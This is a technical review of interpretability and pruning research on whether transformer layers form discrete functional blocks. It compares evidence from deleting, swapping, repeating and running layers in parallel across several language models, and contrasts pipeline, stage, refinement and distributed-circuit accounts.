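# Do transformer layers form discrete functional blocks? Evidence from removing, skipping and repeating layers

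## What would it mean for transformer layers to form discrete functional blocks?

In 2026 several independent researchers reported that large language models contain "reasoning circuits", short runs of adjacent layers that act as indivisible units of reasoning. Their evidence was that models scored higher on reasoning tests when the text passed through such a run twice, with no change to the models' weights.

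Ng (2026), in *LLM Neuroanatomy*, described a model altered in this way that took first place on a public leaderboard of open models. In his announcement of the work, posted as dnhkng and titled *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, he inferred that training produces circuits that "only work when preserved whole". A higher test score alone does not establish this claim about how a model is organised, because other arrangements of the same layers might produce the same score. Those alternatives need spelling out first.

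### Layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, with 32 in Llama2-7B and 80 in Llama2-70B. After the last layer, the unembedding step converts a token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, followed by a feed-forward sublayer, which transforms each token's vector separately. All the layers share the same design and differ only in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

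Many papers call a single transformer layer a "transformer block". Here, "block" means a run of two or more consecutive layers, which is what the 2026 claim is about. A discrete functional block would be a run with sharp boundaries that does an identifiable job and works only as a whole.

A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes a change and adds it. Noh, Choi and Kim (2026), in *QTALE*, a paper on running models more cheaply, write the standard update as

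x(l+1) = x(l) + f_l(x(l))

where x(l) stands for the token vectors that enter layer l, and f_l for everything the layer computes from them. With a_l for the attention sublayer and m_l for the feed-forward sublayer, f_l(x) = a_l(x) + m_l(x + a_l(x)), leaving out the steps that rescale each sublayer's input. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. At any depth it is simply the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

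In a three-layer transformer, layer 1 adds f₁(e) to the embedding e, so layer 2 receives u = e + f₁(e). Layer 2 adds f₂(u), so layer 3 receives v = u + f₂(u). Layer 3 adds f₃(v), so the final vector is v + f₃(v).

Deleting layer 2 (also called layer ablation) passes u straight to layer 3. This removes the term f₂(u) but leaves layer 1's contribution unchanged. Swapping layers 2 and 3 also gives layer 3 the input u, but layer 2 still runs afterwards, on u + f₃(u), so its contribution comes late and from an altered input. Comparing the two interventions therefore helps to separate the harm of giving a layer the wrong input from the harm of losing a layer's output.

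Repeating layer 2 gives layer 3 the vector v + f₂(v). Layer 2 has then added to the stream twice, and its second addition is computed from a vector that already contains its first, which never happened in training. A block made of layers 2 and 3 can be repeated in the order 2, 3, 2, 3 or 2, 2, 3, 3. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) calls the first middle-stack looping and the second middle-layer looping. The reasoning-circuit reports concern the first, in which the whole block is repeated.

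Early exit applies the unembedding partway up the stack, for example to v, which amounts to deleting every later layer. Layer pruning deletes layers permanently to make a model smaller. In layer skipping, the layers to skip are chosen at run time and may differ from token to token. In one system that Noh and colleagues describe, a small router at every layer selects either x + f(x) or x.

A transformer can survive having layers removed, skipped or repeated in large part because each layer's output is added to its input. Without this addition, three layers would compute f₃(f₂(f₁(e))), and removing f₂ would give f₃ an input quite unlike its usual one. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) compared image classifiers with and without the addition in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. Deleting any one layer from VGG, a 15-layer network without it, reduced accuracy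 to chance. Deleting part of a 110-layer residual network barely changed its performance, unless that part shrank the image. Their explanation was that a signal can enter or bypass each of n residual layers, which gives 2ⁿ routes from input to output, so deleting one layer closes half of the routes, whereas in VGG it closes the only one.

So if a model still works after a layer is deleted, that is weak evidence against discrete blocks, because the architecture makes this possible whatever the layers have learned. The architecture doesn't guarantee that the model will still work, though, because a layer can learn to cancel part of what it receives, and Elhage and colleagues found hints of components that do. The size of a layer's update also doesn't show how much the layer matters. An attention head, one of the parallel units inside an attention sublayer, often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions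 of a stream that may have thousands, so a small update can still carry information that a later layer needs.

### Four pictures of the stack

The reasoning-circuit reports assume something close to a pipeline of separate modules, in which a few layers do one job and pass the result to the next few. *CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) gives the most specific version. It reports that the blocks are typically three to five layers wide in models of 22 to 40 layers, and that moving the repeated block by a single layer removes the gain from repetition or harms performance. If this view is right, a model could have a reasoning module much as a program has a subroutine.

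In a looser arrangement, layers form large stages, each with its own function but no exact first or last layer. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, hypothesized four such stages after deleting and swapping layers in older models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. In their hypothesis, early layers assemble tokens into whole words and names. The next stage builds up features of the text, with little progress towards a prediction. From about halfway through the model, layers convert those features into candidate next tokens, and the last layers sharpen the choice by suppressing what no longer helps. They call the boundaries "fuzzy" because two stages can be under way in the same layer, and different kinds of token may go through them differently.

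Iterative refinement is the view that successive layers make small corrections to one shared estimate. It comes from work on residual networks for images. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, set it against the then usual assumption that every layer computes a new and more abstract representation. If that were so, deleting a layer should wreck the input of the next one, and shuffling layers should be worse still. Veit and colleagues had found neither. Greff and colleagues proposed that the first layer in a group makes a rough estimate of a set of features and that the rest of the group improves the estimate without changing what the features stand for. Formally, for feature i after layer k,

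E[aᵢᵏ − Aᵢ] = 0

where aᵢᵏ is the current estimate, Aᵢ is the value on which the group is converging, and E is the average over inputs. It follows that each layer's addition to a feature also averages zero: it raises the estimate for some images and lowers it for others. They checked this on 5,000 images in a 50-layer network. In three of its four groups of layers the average error was close to zero, and within each group the spread of the errors shrank from layer to layer, as refinement requires. The last group systematically underestimated its final values.

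They proposed that refinement happens within groups of layers rather than across the whole network, and that the representation jumps to a new level between groups, where the network changes the size of its vectors. A standard transformer's residual stream has the same width at every layer, so if a language model has borders between groups of layers, training must have produced them.

Later authors applied the refinement view to language models. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, treat depth mainly as the number of refinement steps that a shared state goes through. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, describe a "Guess-then-Refine" pattern, in which predictions read from the early layers are mostly very common tokens and later layers replace them with ones that fit the context. Layers can share a format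 without being interchangeable, though. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, compare the middle layers to painters on an assembly line who all understand the same canvas but specialise in different objects. When they replaced the middle layers of Llama2-7B with copies of the centre one, scores fell faster than when they skipped those layers.

Mechanisms might instead be spread over many layers, with several mechanisms sharing each layer. The residual stream makes this possible. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying one layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights gives a direct connection between the two, however many layers lie between them, and that different pairs of layers can use different parts of the stream without interfering. A mechanism might have components in layers 4, 11 and 20, while the layers in between do unrelated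 work. Interpretability researchers usually call this kind of structure a circuit, meaning a set of components and connections that need not be adjacent. A run of neighbouring layers would then contain parts of many mechanisms, and its boundaries would be arbitrary.

These pictures can be true together. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of transformers that make predictions from tables of data, calls specialised components and iterative inference "non-competing" hypotheses. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) also found mixed evidence, using a different approach, in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. They reasoned that if layers build successive levels of abstraction, easy inputs should stop changing early, and a deeper model should begin with a shallower model's first layers and add new ones on top. If layers instead refine a common estimate, or average out one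 another's errors, each layer of a deeper model should make a smaller change. In Pythia-410m, a small open model, the first and last layers turned the vectors by nearly a right angle, while most middle layers turned them by similar small amounts. No single account fitted the whole stack. The first and last layers look specialised, while the middle layers, where Ng found his block, look much more even.

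In their pure forms the four pictures predict different results:

| Picture | Deletion | Swapping | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline of separate modules | Losing any layer of a block costs that block's whole ability | Breaks the block, even between neighbours | Helps for the exact block; a part of it does nothing or harms |
| Broad stages | Effect changes gradually with depth | Mild inside a stage, worse across distant ones | Tolerable inside a stage, with no exact best length |
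| Iterative refinement | Small loss that grows smoothly with the number of layers removed | Little harm | Small effect from almost any middle layers, single ones included |
| Mechanisms spread over many layers | Partial loss in several abilities at once | Harm where one layer needs the other's output | Best block shifts from task to task |

### Five tests for a discrete block

Interpretability researchers have faced a similar question about what counts as a circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* sets out three criteria: a circuit should preserve the model's behaviour, the behaviour should be localised in the circuit, and the circuit should contain nothing superfluous. Circuits that researchers had found in trained models met these criteria to varying degrees. Blocks of layers are probably discrete to varying degrees too, but five tests distinguish a discrete block from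 the alternatives.

The first requirement for a discrete block is sharp boundaries, because without them we can't tell which layers belong to it. Moving either edge by one layer should remove most of the effect. Testing this requires shifting the edges one layer at a time, and Panuganti's sweeps on two 7-billion-parameter models were too coarse because they moved the block five layers at a time. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) repeated and removed every possible run of layers in Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model, on part of a general-knowledge and reasoning benchmark. Accuracy collapsed for runs that straddled layer 6, and from layer 25 onwards removal changed from harmful to roughly neutral. Both borders coincided with changes in the predictions decoded from the layers' states. But the region between them is about 19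 layers long, and the best run to repeat, layers 18–22, lay inside it. This looks more like a broad stage with a surprisingly hard edge than a chain of small modules. The result also comes from one model on one benchmark, and Westerhoff and colleagues call it correlational.

A discrete block should also fail when only part of it is used. Ng reported this for repetition, where repeating a single layer brought no improvement and about seven layers were needed. Deletion is a stricter test. If a block of five layers works only as a whole, removing one layer should hurt the block's ability about as much as removing all five. If the layers instead refine a shared result step by step, the loss should grow with the number removed.

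Damage to a reasoning block should reduce reasoning but leave other abilities, such as recalling facts, largely intact. Ideally, damage to some other block should show the opposite pattern. A fall in one score is not enough evidence, because some tasks are more fragile than others. Sun and colleagues found that mathematics and abstract reasoning declined most steeply under most of their rearrangements of the middle layers. A researcher who damages an arbitrary stretch of the middle layers and tests only mathematics could easily conclude, wrongly, that those layers specialize in mathematics.

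Layers in a block should depend on one another more than on layers outside it. Suppose the block is layers 8 to 11. Subtracting layer 8's output from the input of layer 10 alone should change what layer 10 computes more than the same subtraction at layer 13 changes what layer 13 computes. The compared layers should be at equal distances on either side of the block's border, since neighbours may depend on each other more strongly everywhere in the stack. Deleting a whole layer is a worse test because of self-repair, in which later components change their output, which compensates for the missing layer and can make a layer that matters in normal running appear dispensable.

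The last test, on which the 2026 reports rest, is whether repeating the whole block brings a benefit that repeating its parts does not. The result should be compared with repeating every shorter run inside the block, runs of the same length elsewhere, and the same layers one at a time. A gain that holds up against all three would be hard to explain by refinement, because a single extra step of refinement should also help a little. Failure is harder to interpret. Lys and colleagues ran every possible block of Gemma 2 2B three times on a test of commonsense reasoning, and every version scored below the unaltered model. They suspect that plain repetition gives layers inputs unlike any in training. If so, even a real block could fail this test in a frozen model.

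## What happens when one layer is removed or two are swapped?

The first experiments of this kind used image classifiers. Veit and colleagues deleted single layers from their 110-layer network with little effect, then deleted several at once. The network had 54 residual modules, each adding one update to the stream, and its error rose smoothly as more modules were removed. Removing ten modules left only about one in a thousand of the original routes from input to output (2⁴⁴ out of 2⁵⁴), but the error rate was still only around 0.2 on a task with ten classes. They then swapped randomly chosen pairs of modules, which puts late transformations before early ones, and the error again rose smoothly with the amount of disorder.

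The study also measured how much routes of different lengths contribute to training, by sending the training signal back along single routes. More than 95% of routes pass through 19 to 35 of the 54 modules, but the signal weakened roughly exponentially with the number of modules it passed through, and routes longer than about 20 modules contributed almost nothing. In effect, the very deep network was trained as a large collection of shallow ones. This doesn't rule out small units of adjacent layers, since a block of three to five layers would fit inside a route of ten.

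In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) extended the deletion test to a transformer, to their knowledge for the first time. The test is in an appendix, as the paper is mainly about reading predictions from intermediate layers. They bypassed each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B in turn and measured how well the model still predicted ordinary text. Only the first layer was crucial, and bypassing any other made the predictions almost imperceptibly worse.

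The same appendix has a more direct test of iterative refinement. Let L(x) be the model's prediction error if it predicted the next token straight from the vector x. To a first approximation,

L(x_final) ≈ L(x(i)) + Σ f_j(x(j)) · g_j

where the sum runs over layer i and all later layers, and g_j is the gradient of L at layer j's input, the direction in which the error grows fastest. If each layer improves the current prediction, each product f_j · g_j should be negative. In Pythia 6.9B it was negative at least 95% of the time at every layer. The cosine between the two vectors never exceeded 0.05 in size, but for random vectors of that dimension a typical value is below 0.001. So the alignment is real and also slight. A cosine of 0.05 means that 0.25% of the update's squared length lies along the direction that would reduce the error fastest. The rest could be information that only later layers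 use, and a layer inside a discrete block could pass this test as well.

### Deletion and swapping in 16 language models

Lad and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of the two interventions. The 2025 revision of their paper covers 16 open models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5), with 12 to 48 layers. In each test, they deleted a single layer or swapped two neighbouring ones, then ran the altered model on a million tokens of text. They mainly measured how much the next-token probabilities changed and how often the altered and original models ranked the same token first.

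Without retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. That range presumably excludes the first layer, because deleting or moving it ruined every model's predictions. The predictions spread over many tokens rather than concentrating on one, as if they no longer depended on the input. Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer is an extension of the embedding and converts each token's vector into the format that later layers use. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, but left the GPT-2 models' predictions largely unchanged.

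Even if 95% of the model's top token choices stayed the same, a 100-token answer would be identical only 0.6% of the time, assuming each choice changed independently of the others. Many of the changes would be harmless, such as one synonym for another, but fewer would be harmless in a chain of calculations. A model that still predicts ordinary text well may therefore have lost much of its ability to reason.

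Lad and colleagues paired each deletion with a swap that differed only in running the displaced layer late instead of leaving it out. In the middle of the stack, swaps did less harm than deletions, so the displaced layer's output still helped even though the layer ran late and on altered input. They note that an earlier study found the same in vision transformers, and they take this result as a sign that some operations commute, meaning that their order makes no difference.

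A short calculation shows what this requires. Suppose layers 3 and 4 come next and the current vector is x. In the normal order they produce x + f₃(x) + f₄(x + f₃(x)). For small updates,

f₄(x + f₃(x)) ≈ f₄(x) + J₄f₃(x)

where J₄ is the matrix of derivatives that gives layer 4's response to a small change in its input. The term J₄f₃(x) is the part of layer 4's output that depends on layer 3 having run first. A swap removes this term and puts J₃f₄(x) in its place, while deleting layer 3 removes both f₃(x) and J₄f₃(x). So a swap does little harm if neither layer responds much to the other's output. It could also do little harm if the two responses happened to be nearly equal.

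Two layers could fail to respond to each other because they do similar work or because they do unrelated work. Lad and colleagues have some evidence on this from Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, where they compared each swapped layer's output with its own normal output and with that of the layer it replaced. In the first half of both models, when a feed-forward sublayer ran one place early, its output was closer to that of the sublayer it replaced than to its own normal output. Its position affected its output more than its weights did, as refinement predicts if neighbouring layers respond to the same remaining error.

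The pattern changed sharply about halfway up. From there, the feed-forward sublayers produced their usual output wherever they ran, and that output was nearly perpendicular to their neighbours'. So the feed-forward sublayers in the first half seem to tolerate swaps because neighbours overlap, and those in the second half because neighbours are specialised and independent. The attention sublayers did not fit this explanation neatly. In the second half of Pythia they became more sensitive to position, while in GPT-2 XL they became more alike.

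### The evidence for four stages

Lad and colleagues combined these results with measurements of attention, neurons and intermediate predictions to support their four stages. The evidence is more direct for some stages than for others.

They found attention heads that carry out the first stage, in which the model assembles tokens into words and names. When a word such as "refurbishments" is split into several tokens, head 5 in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B moves information from the earlier tokens to the last one. The head did not show this pattern on a control set without split words. Attention in the early layers is also strongly biased towards nearby tokens and becomes less local with depth. The heads that assemble words are more common in the first half of the model, but they are not confined to its first few layers.

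For the second stage, the building of features, they trained simple classifiers on each layer's vectors to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". The classifiers did best on the middle layers, but even there they were right less than 65% of the time on a two-way choice. At the same depths, predictions decoded from the stream were still spread over many tokens, so the model was not yet using information about meaning to narrow down the next word. The classifier results show where this information is easiest to read, but not that those layers specialize in building it.

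From around the midpoint, the decoded predictions converge steadily on the final one. "Prediction neurons", feed-forward units whose output weights strongly raise the scores of a small set of tokens, appear at about the same depth. They become more common through the later layers until "suppression neurons", which lower the scores of particular tokens, outnumber them near the end. Lad and colleagues identify the rise of prediction neurons with the third stage and the shift to suppression neurons with the fourth. They also report that feed-forward outputs are largest in the final layers, and that repeating a stretch of layers in the second half made the final predictions more concentrated, as expected of a sharpening stage.

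Most of these measurements change gradually. But when Lad and colleagues compare the vectors at different depths, they find block-like groups of neighbouring layers whose vectors resemble one another more than those of other layers. Sun and colleagues report similar groups in Llama2-13B: layer 0, layers 1–3, the long middle, and the last one or two layers.

Borders in a similarity map can be misleading. Belrose and colleagues found an apparent border at layer 4 of Pythia 12B, but it came from just two of the vector's thousands of coordinates, whose values were so extreme from layer 4 onwards that they dominated the comparison. Without these two, the border disappeared and the vectors changed smoothly with depth. Other borders might remain after such a check, but a border alone does not show that the layers on either side have different functions.

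### Reversing, shuffling and running layers side by side

Swapping two neighbouring layers is a mild disturbance. Sun and colleagues tested larger ones by rearranging whole stretches of the middle layers, mainly in the 32-layer Llama2-7B. They kept the first and last layers in place and left the weights unchanged. They scored the results on five benchmarks, scaled so that 0 means guessing and 1 means the original model's score, and took the median.

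Reversing the middle layers did less harm than skipping them, and running them in random order, averaged over ten shuffles, did the least harm. Sun and colleagues suggest that random order beats reversal because it leaves some pairs of layers in their trained order by chance. Scores fell gradually as the reordered stretch grew longer. Layers therefore remain useful even when their input comes from a middle layer far from the one that normally precedes them. This is much stronger evidence for a shared format than the results of swapping neighbouring layers.

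Sun and colleagues also ran the middle layers in parallel, giving each the same input and averaging their outputs, so that none could use another's result. This did more harm than reversing the layers but less than skipping them. Feeding the average back through the same layers, for three passes in total, did the least harm of all the rearrangements. They had expected repetition to help somewhat because, in their analogy of layers as painters, one who specialises in wheels might add them only after another has painted the car.

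A simpler reason may be that averaging shrinks each layer's update. If M layers each produce x + f_i(x), their average is x plus the average update, so each layer contributes only 1/M of its usual amount. A single pass loses most of the middle layers' combined contribution as well as their order, and about M passes would restore the contribution. Consistent with this, Sun and colleagues found that the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers. The damage from one pass therefore overstates how much the order matters, and the gain from looping is only weak evidence that one layer depends on another's output.

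Running layers in parallel led to a gradual decline on every benchmark except GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, where performance broke down. In one example, the altered model planned the solution correctly but got the arithmetic wrong, giving 3 × 16.50 as 50.50. Sun and colleagues conclude that mathematical and reasoning tasks depend more on layer order than tasks such as commonsense sentence completion. Answer length could explain part of the difference, since GSM8K requires a written solution in which one wrong token can spoil the result. But it can't explain all of it, because scores on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, also fell steeply under most of the rearrangements.

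The pattern held fairly well across models. Sun and colleagues found that Llama2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters declined in much the same way when skipped layers were measured as a percentage of the stack. Mistral-7B closely resembled Llama2-7B. Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order, even though Belrose and colleagues had found that almost any single layer could be removed from a Pythia model of that size. A model can therefore work without any one middle layer and still depend on the order of many.

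### Single layers that a model cannot lose

More recent work has found exceptions in the middle of the stack as well. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, deleted single layers from OLMo, Mistral and Pythia and measured accuracy on ten datasets. Removing layer 16 of OLMo, a 32-layer model, cut accuracy by 66% on average and reduced it to chance on the harder ARC questions. Layer 8 was also critical. Some deletions helped. Without layer 23, Mistral scored about 25% higher on a set of mathematics problems but about 6% lower on a set of programming tasks.

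They score the importance of layer l on a dataset as

1 − max(A₋ₗ − r, 0) / max(A − r, 0)

where A is the full model's accuracy, A₋ₗ is its accuracy without the layer and r is the accuracy of guessing. A score of 1 means that the model has lost everything it could do above chance, and a negative score means that the deletion helped. An average over ordinary text can miss effects that show up in this measure, because a model may predict most words correctly and still fail at a particular task.

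OLMo's layer 16 barely changes the direction of the vectors that pass through it. Hinostroza and colleagues attribute its importance to a snowball effect, in which later layers amplify a small change. They also prove that, for any dataset without repeated inputs, one can construct a transformer that answers every item correctly but gets every item wrong without the layer that changes its input least.

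A layer that a model can't do without isn't necessarily evidence of discrete modules. If a block of adjacent layers worked only as a whole, the critical layers should come in runs, but the two that stand out in OLMo are eight layers apart. A single critical layer could also produce what looks like a sharp boundary. The collapse that Westerhoff and colleagues found around layer 6 of Qwen3-8B might mean that a module ends there, or only that any disturbance of layer 6 breaks the model. Removing and repeating that layer alone would help to distinguish between these explanations.

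### What does a small deletion effect prove?

A layer can do important work even if deleting it does little harm, because other layers can compensate for its loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this self-repair in *The Hydra Effect*, using language models that were recalling facts. When they removed the output of one attention sublayer, another layer changed its contribution to the score of the most likely next token in a way that compensated for the loss.

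The reason lies in the way layers add up. Deleting layer l changes the final vector by

−f_l(x(l)) + Σ Δf_k

where the sum runs over all later layers and Δf_k is the change in layer k's output that follows from its altered input. The first term is the direct loss. Self-repair occurs when the sum points the other way and cancels part of that loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer normally adds 2.0 to the score of the correct token. After its deletion, a later attention sublayer adds 1.2 instead of 0.5, and a late feed-forward sublayer subtracts 0.3 instead of 0.8. The score falls by only 0.8. Anyone who measured the final score alone would put the layer's contribution at less than half of what it normally is.

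Changes like the second one in this example are likely given how the models normally behave. McGrath and colleagues found that late feed-forward sublayers tend to lower the score of whichever token is most likely. If an earlier deletion has already lowered that score, these sublayers may subtract less from it, which would offset part of the drop without any backup component.

Normalisation can produce a similar effect with no change in any later layer. Before the unembedding, the model rescales the final vector to a standard size. Suppose a layer's output has length 6 and is perpendicular to the sum of everything else in the stream, which has length 8. The full vector has length 10. Deleting the layer reduces the length to 8, so rescaling makes the remaining contributions 10/8 = 1.25 times as large as before. If these had added 4 to the correct token's score and the deleted layer had added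 1, the total would be 5 both before and after the deletion, and the layer would appear to do nothing for this token. However, the remaining contributions to every rival token grow by the same factor, so the prediction may change even if the correct token's score doesn't.

A middle layer's output is usually a much smaller part of the stream. If it's a tenth as long as the rest and perpendicular to it, deleting the layer scales up the rest by only about 0.5%. That can still make up for a fair share of a small loss. If the other contributions add up to 20 and the deleted layer added 0.3, rescaling restores 0.1, a third of what was lost. The model also normalises the input to each sublayer, so later layers receive the remaining information at slightly higher strength.

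McGrath and colleagues found self-repair even in models trained without dropout, which is sometimes given as its cause because it switches off random parts of the network during training and so rewards backups. One explanation is iterative refinement, since a layer that corrects the current error will correct more when a deletion has made the error larger. Lad and colleagues cite Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) in support of this view. It may not be the only explanation, because McGrath and colleagues also found that deleting one layer usually affects only a few later layers. If all the later layers were refining one shared estimate, we would expect most of them to respond at least a little. Strong responses from only a few layers fit better with specialised parts that can stand in for one another.

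In a test for discrete blocks, deleting a layer may have little effect for at least three reasons: the layer does little, other layers already do the same thing, or other layers start doing it only when the layer is missing. Distinguishing these possibilities requires measuring what each later layer does before and after the deletion, as well as the final prediction.

### Bypassing a layer or replacing its output by an average

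The damage also depends on what takes the place of the missing output. One can split any layer's output into two parts,

f_l(x) = m_l + d_l(x)

where m_l is the average output over many texts and d_l(x) is the part that varies with the input. Bypassing the layer removes both. Replacing its output by the average keeps m_l and removes only d_l(x).

The constant part carries no information about the text, but later layers may have adapted to its presence. Removing it can then do harm that has nothing to do with losing a computation. Belrose and colleagues make this point about single directions in the residual stream. If the vectors always have a large and nearly constant value along some direction, setting that value to zero can raise the error sharply and make the direction look informative. In their experiments on directions they therefore used

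x′ = x + P(x̄ − x)

where x̄ is the average vector and P picks out the direction under test. When they deleted whole layers, though, they used a plain bypass. So did Lad and colleagues, who wanted the deletions to match their swaps.

For most middle layers, the choice between skipping a layer and replacing its output with its average probably makes little difference to the conclusion, because performance barely fell even when both the average and the text-specific part were removed. The choice matters for layers that do great harm when skipped, such as the first layer and layer 16 in OLMo. These layers could be important because they compute something specific to each text or because they add a fixed offset that later layers require. Replacing their output with its average would distinguish the two explanations. If accuracy recovered, the layer would be essential for its fixed offset rather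 than for a text-specific computation.

Replacing a layer's output with its average can also mislead. If the layer writes one of two very different vectors depending on the text, the average resembles neither, and later layers again receive an input unlike any in training. Researchers sometimes substitute the layer's output on a different text, which is an output the layer really produces but carries information about the wrong text. A bypass is the natural test for pruning, since the layer will be gone, but the average or the substitute is usually better for studying what a layer computes. The constant part of each layer's output also matters when a block is repeated, because the second pass adds it again whether or not the block has anything new to compute.

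### Which pictures does tolerance of swapping disfavour?

The idea that layers form a pipeline of separate modules fits this evidence worst. Swapping two neighbouring layers should break a module, but in the middle of the models that Lad and colleagues tested, it mostly did not. A weaker version of the idea could still hold if the layers inside a module work largely independently and only the modules must run in order. In that case, though, there is little reason to expect a module to work only as a whole, as Ng claimed his circuits do.

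The results also only partly support the simplest form of iterative refinement. It explains why a layer in the first half, moved one place earlier, can partly substitute for the layer it replaces, but not why the feed-forward sublayers in the second half are so unlike their neighbours, or why copies of one middle layer are such a poor substitute for the different layers around it. The results fit better with a version in which layers read and write a common format but make different contributions to it.

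The results fit well with the idea that layers form broad stages, particularly the fragile first layer and the change about halfway up. They also fit with mechanisms spread over many layers. Swapping neighbouring layers can't easily distinguish between these explanations, because a mechanism with parts in layers 4, 11 and 20 keeps them in the right order when layers 11 and 12 are swapped. Running all the middle layers in parallel does break that order, and performance on mathematics then falls most.

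The evidence against the pipeline view is also weakest for reasoning. Lad and colleagues swapped neighbouring layers and measured the effect on ordinary text, two benchmarks of word prediction and commonsense, and easy science questions. Sun and colleagues tested only word prediction. If the model needed a block only for multi-step reasoning, disrupting that block would hardly affect any of these results. To test for such a block, researchers would need to swap each pair of neighbouring layers in turn and score the model on mathematics as well as on tasks that need no reasoning.

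## How many layers can be pruned, and how are they chosen?

Much of the published data on deleting several layers at once comes from papers on layer pruning, so these papers are useful for testing the pipeline view. If layers form discrete blocks, deleting one whole block should do less damage than deleting the same number of layers spread across several blocks, because every block that loses a layer would stop working.

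Most pruning methods first run sample texts, called the calibration set, through the model to score its layers. They then delete the lowest-scoring layers and sometimes add recovery training, which adjusts the remaining weights.

### Three rules for choosing layers

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, rank layers by Block Influence, which measures how far a layer turns the vectors that pass through it. Despite its name, it is a score for a single layer:

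BI(l) = 1 − E[cos(x(l), x(l+1))]

where x(l) is a token's vector on entering layer l, x(l+1) is the same token's vector on leaving it, and E is the average over tokens and texts. They score every layer of the intact model once and delete those with the lowest scores.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, compare vectors that lie further apart. To remove n layers, they calculate an angular distance for every possible starting layer l:

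d(l, n) = arccos(c) / π

where c is the cosine between x(l) and x(l+n). The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions. They use only the last token of each text, since no other token's vector depends on the whole text. They then delete the n layers that start where the distance is smallest, so the rule always removes one unbroken run.

The two rules can select different layers for removal even though both rely on the cosine. Suppose one layer turns (1, 0) into (1, 1) and the next turns it back into (1, 0). Each layer has a Block Influence of 0.29, which is high enough that both would probably stay. The angular distance across the pair is zero, so Gromov and colleagues' rule would delete both.

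*SLEB* (2024) measures the loss (the model's average prediction error) on the calibration texts with each layer deleted in turn, then permanently removes the layer whose deletion gives the lowest loss. It repeats this on the shortened model until 10% or 20% of the layers are gone, with no recovery training. The procedure is greedy, meaning that it makes the best single removal at each step and never puts a layer back. Removing 8 of 32 layers this way takes 228 trials, while testing every possible set of 8 would take about 10.5 million. Only 25 of those sets consist of consecutive layers.

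A small example shows what the geometric rules can miss. Suppose a token's vector is (1, 0) and a layer adds (0, 0.2), giving (1, 0.2). The cosine between the old and new vectors is 1/√1.04, or 0.981, so the Block Influence is 0.019. The angle between them is 0.197 radians, which gives an angular distance of 0.063. Both scores are close to zero, so both rules would probably delete the layer.

Now suppose that a later layer reads only the second coordinate, and the model answers "yes" if it is positive and "no" if it is negative. The earlier layer adds 0.2 for some questions and subtracts 0.2 for others, with the same low score either way. Without it, the second coordinate is always zero, so the model's answer can't depend on the question. Another layer might add 1 to a third coordinate that no later layer reads. That layer would score much higher and stay, although it contributes nothing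 to the answer. Hinostroza and colleagues use both effects to prove that the layer with the lowest cosine score can be essential. Their proof combines a small change that later layers amplify with large changes in directions that don't affect the answer.

Greedy removal would keep the essential layer if the calibration texts contained such questions. If they didn't, it could make the same mistake.

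### What the first studies removed

Men and colleagues pruned about a quarter of the layers from four models released in 2023, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama2 and Baichuan2. Without recovery training, the models kept 85–92% of their average score on 13 benchmarks. Llama2-13B lost 10 of its 40 layers, and its average fell from 55.1 to 50.5. The paper's results table shows its score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, falling from 55.0 to 54.7, although the introduction gives 52.2 for the same deletion.

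These percentages make pruning look a little safer than it is, because they include points that a model could get by guessing. Llama2-7B began at 33% on a task with three possible answers and at 50% on one with two, so pruning could hardly lower either score. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best of four endings to a passage, its score fell from 71.3 to 53.0. It kept 74% of its original score, but only 61% of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing. Its score for writing summaries fell almost to zero.

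Ranking layers by Block Influence mostly selected late ones for removal, since they change the vectors' direction least, but the last layer was an exception. Deleting it raised Llama2-7B's perplexity from 7.6 to 13.4. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Deleting only the last layer's feed-forward sublayer raised perplexity to 12.4, while deleting only its attention sublayer had almost no effect. Men and colleagues concluded that the last feed-forward sublayer is effectively part of the unembedding.

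Gromov and colleagues went much further. They pruned seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters, with and without recovery training on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. Accuracy on MMLU stayed fairly flat as they removed more layers, then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came after they had removed 45–55% of the layers in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the Qwen models. Recovery training delayed it only slightly.

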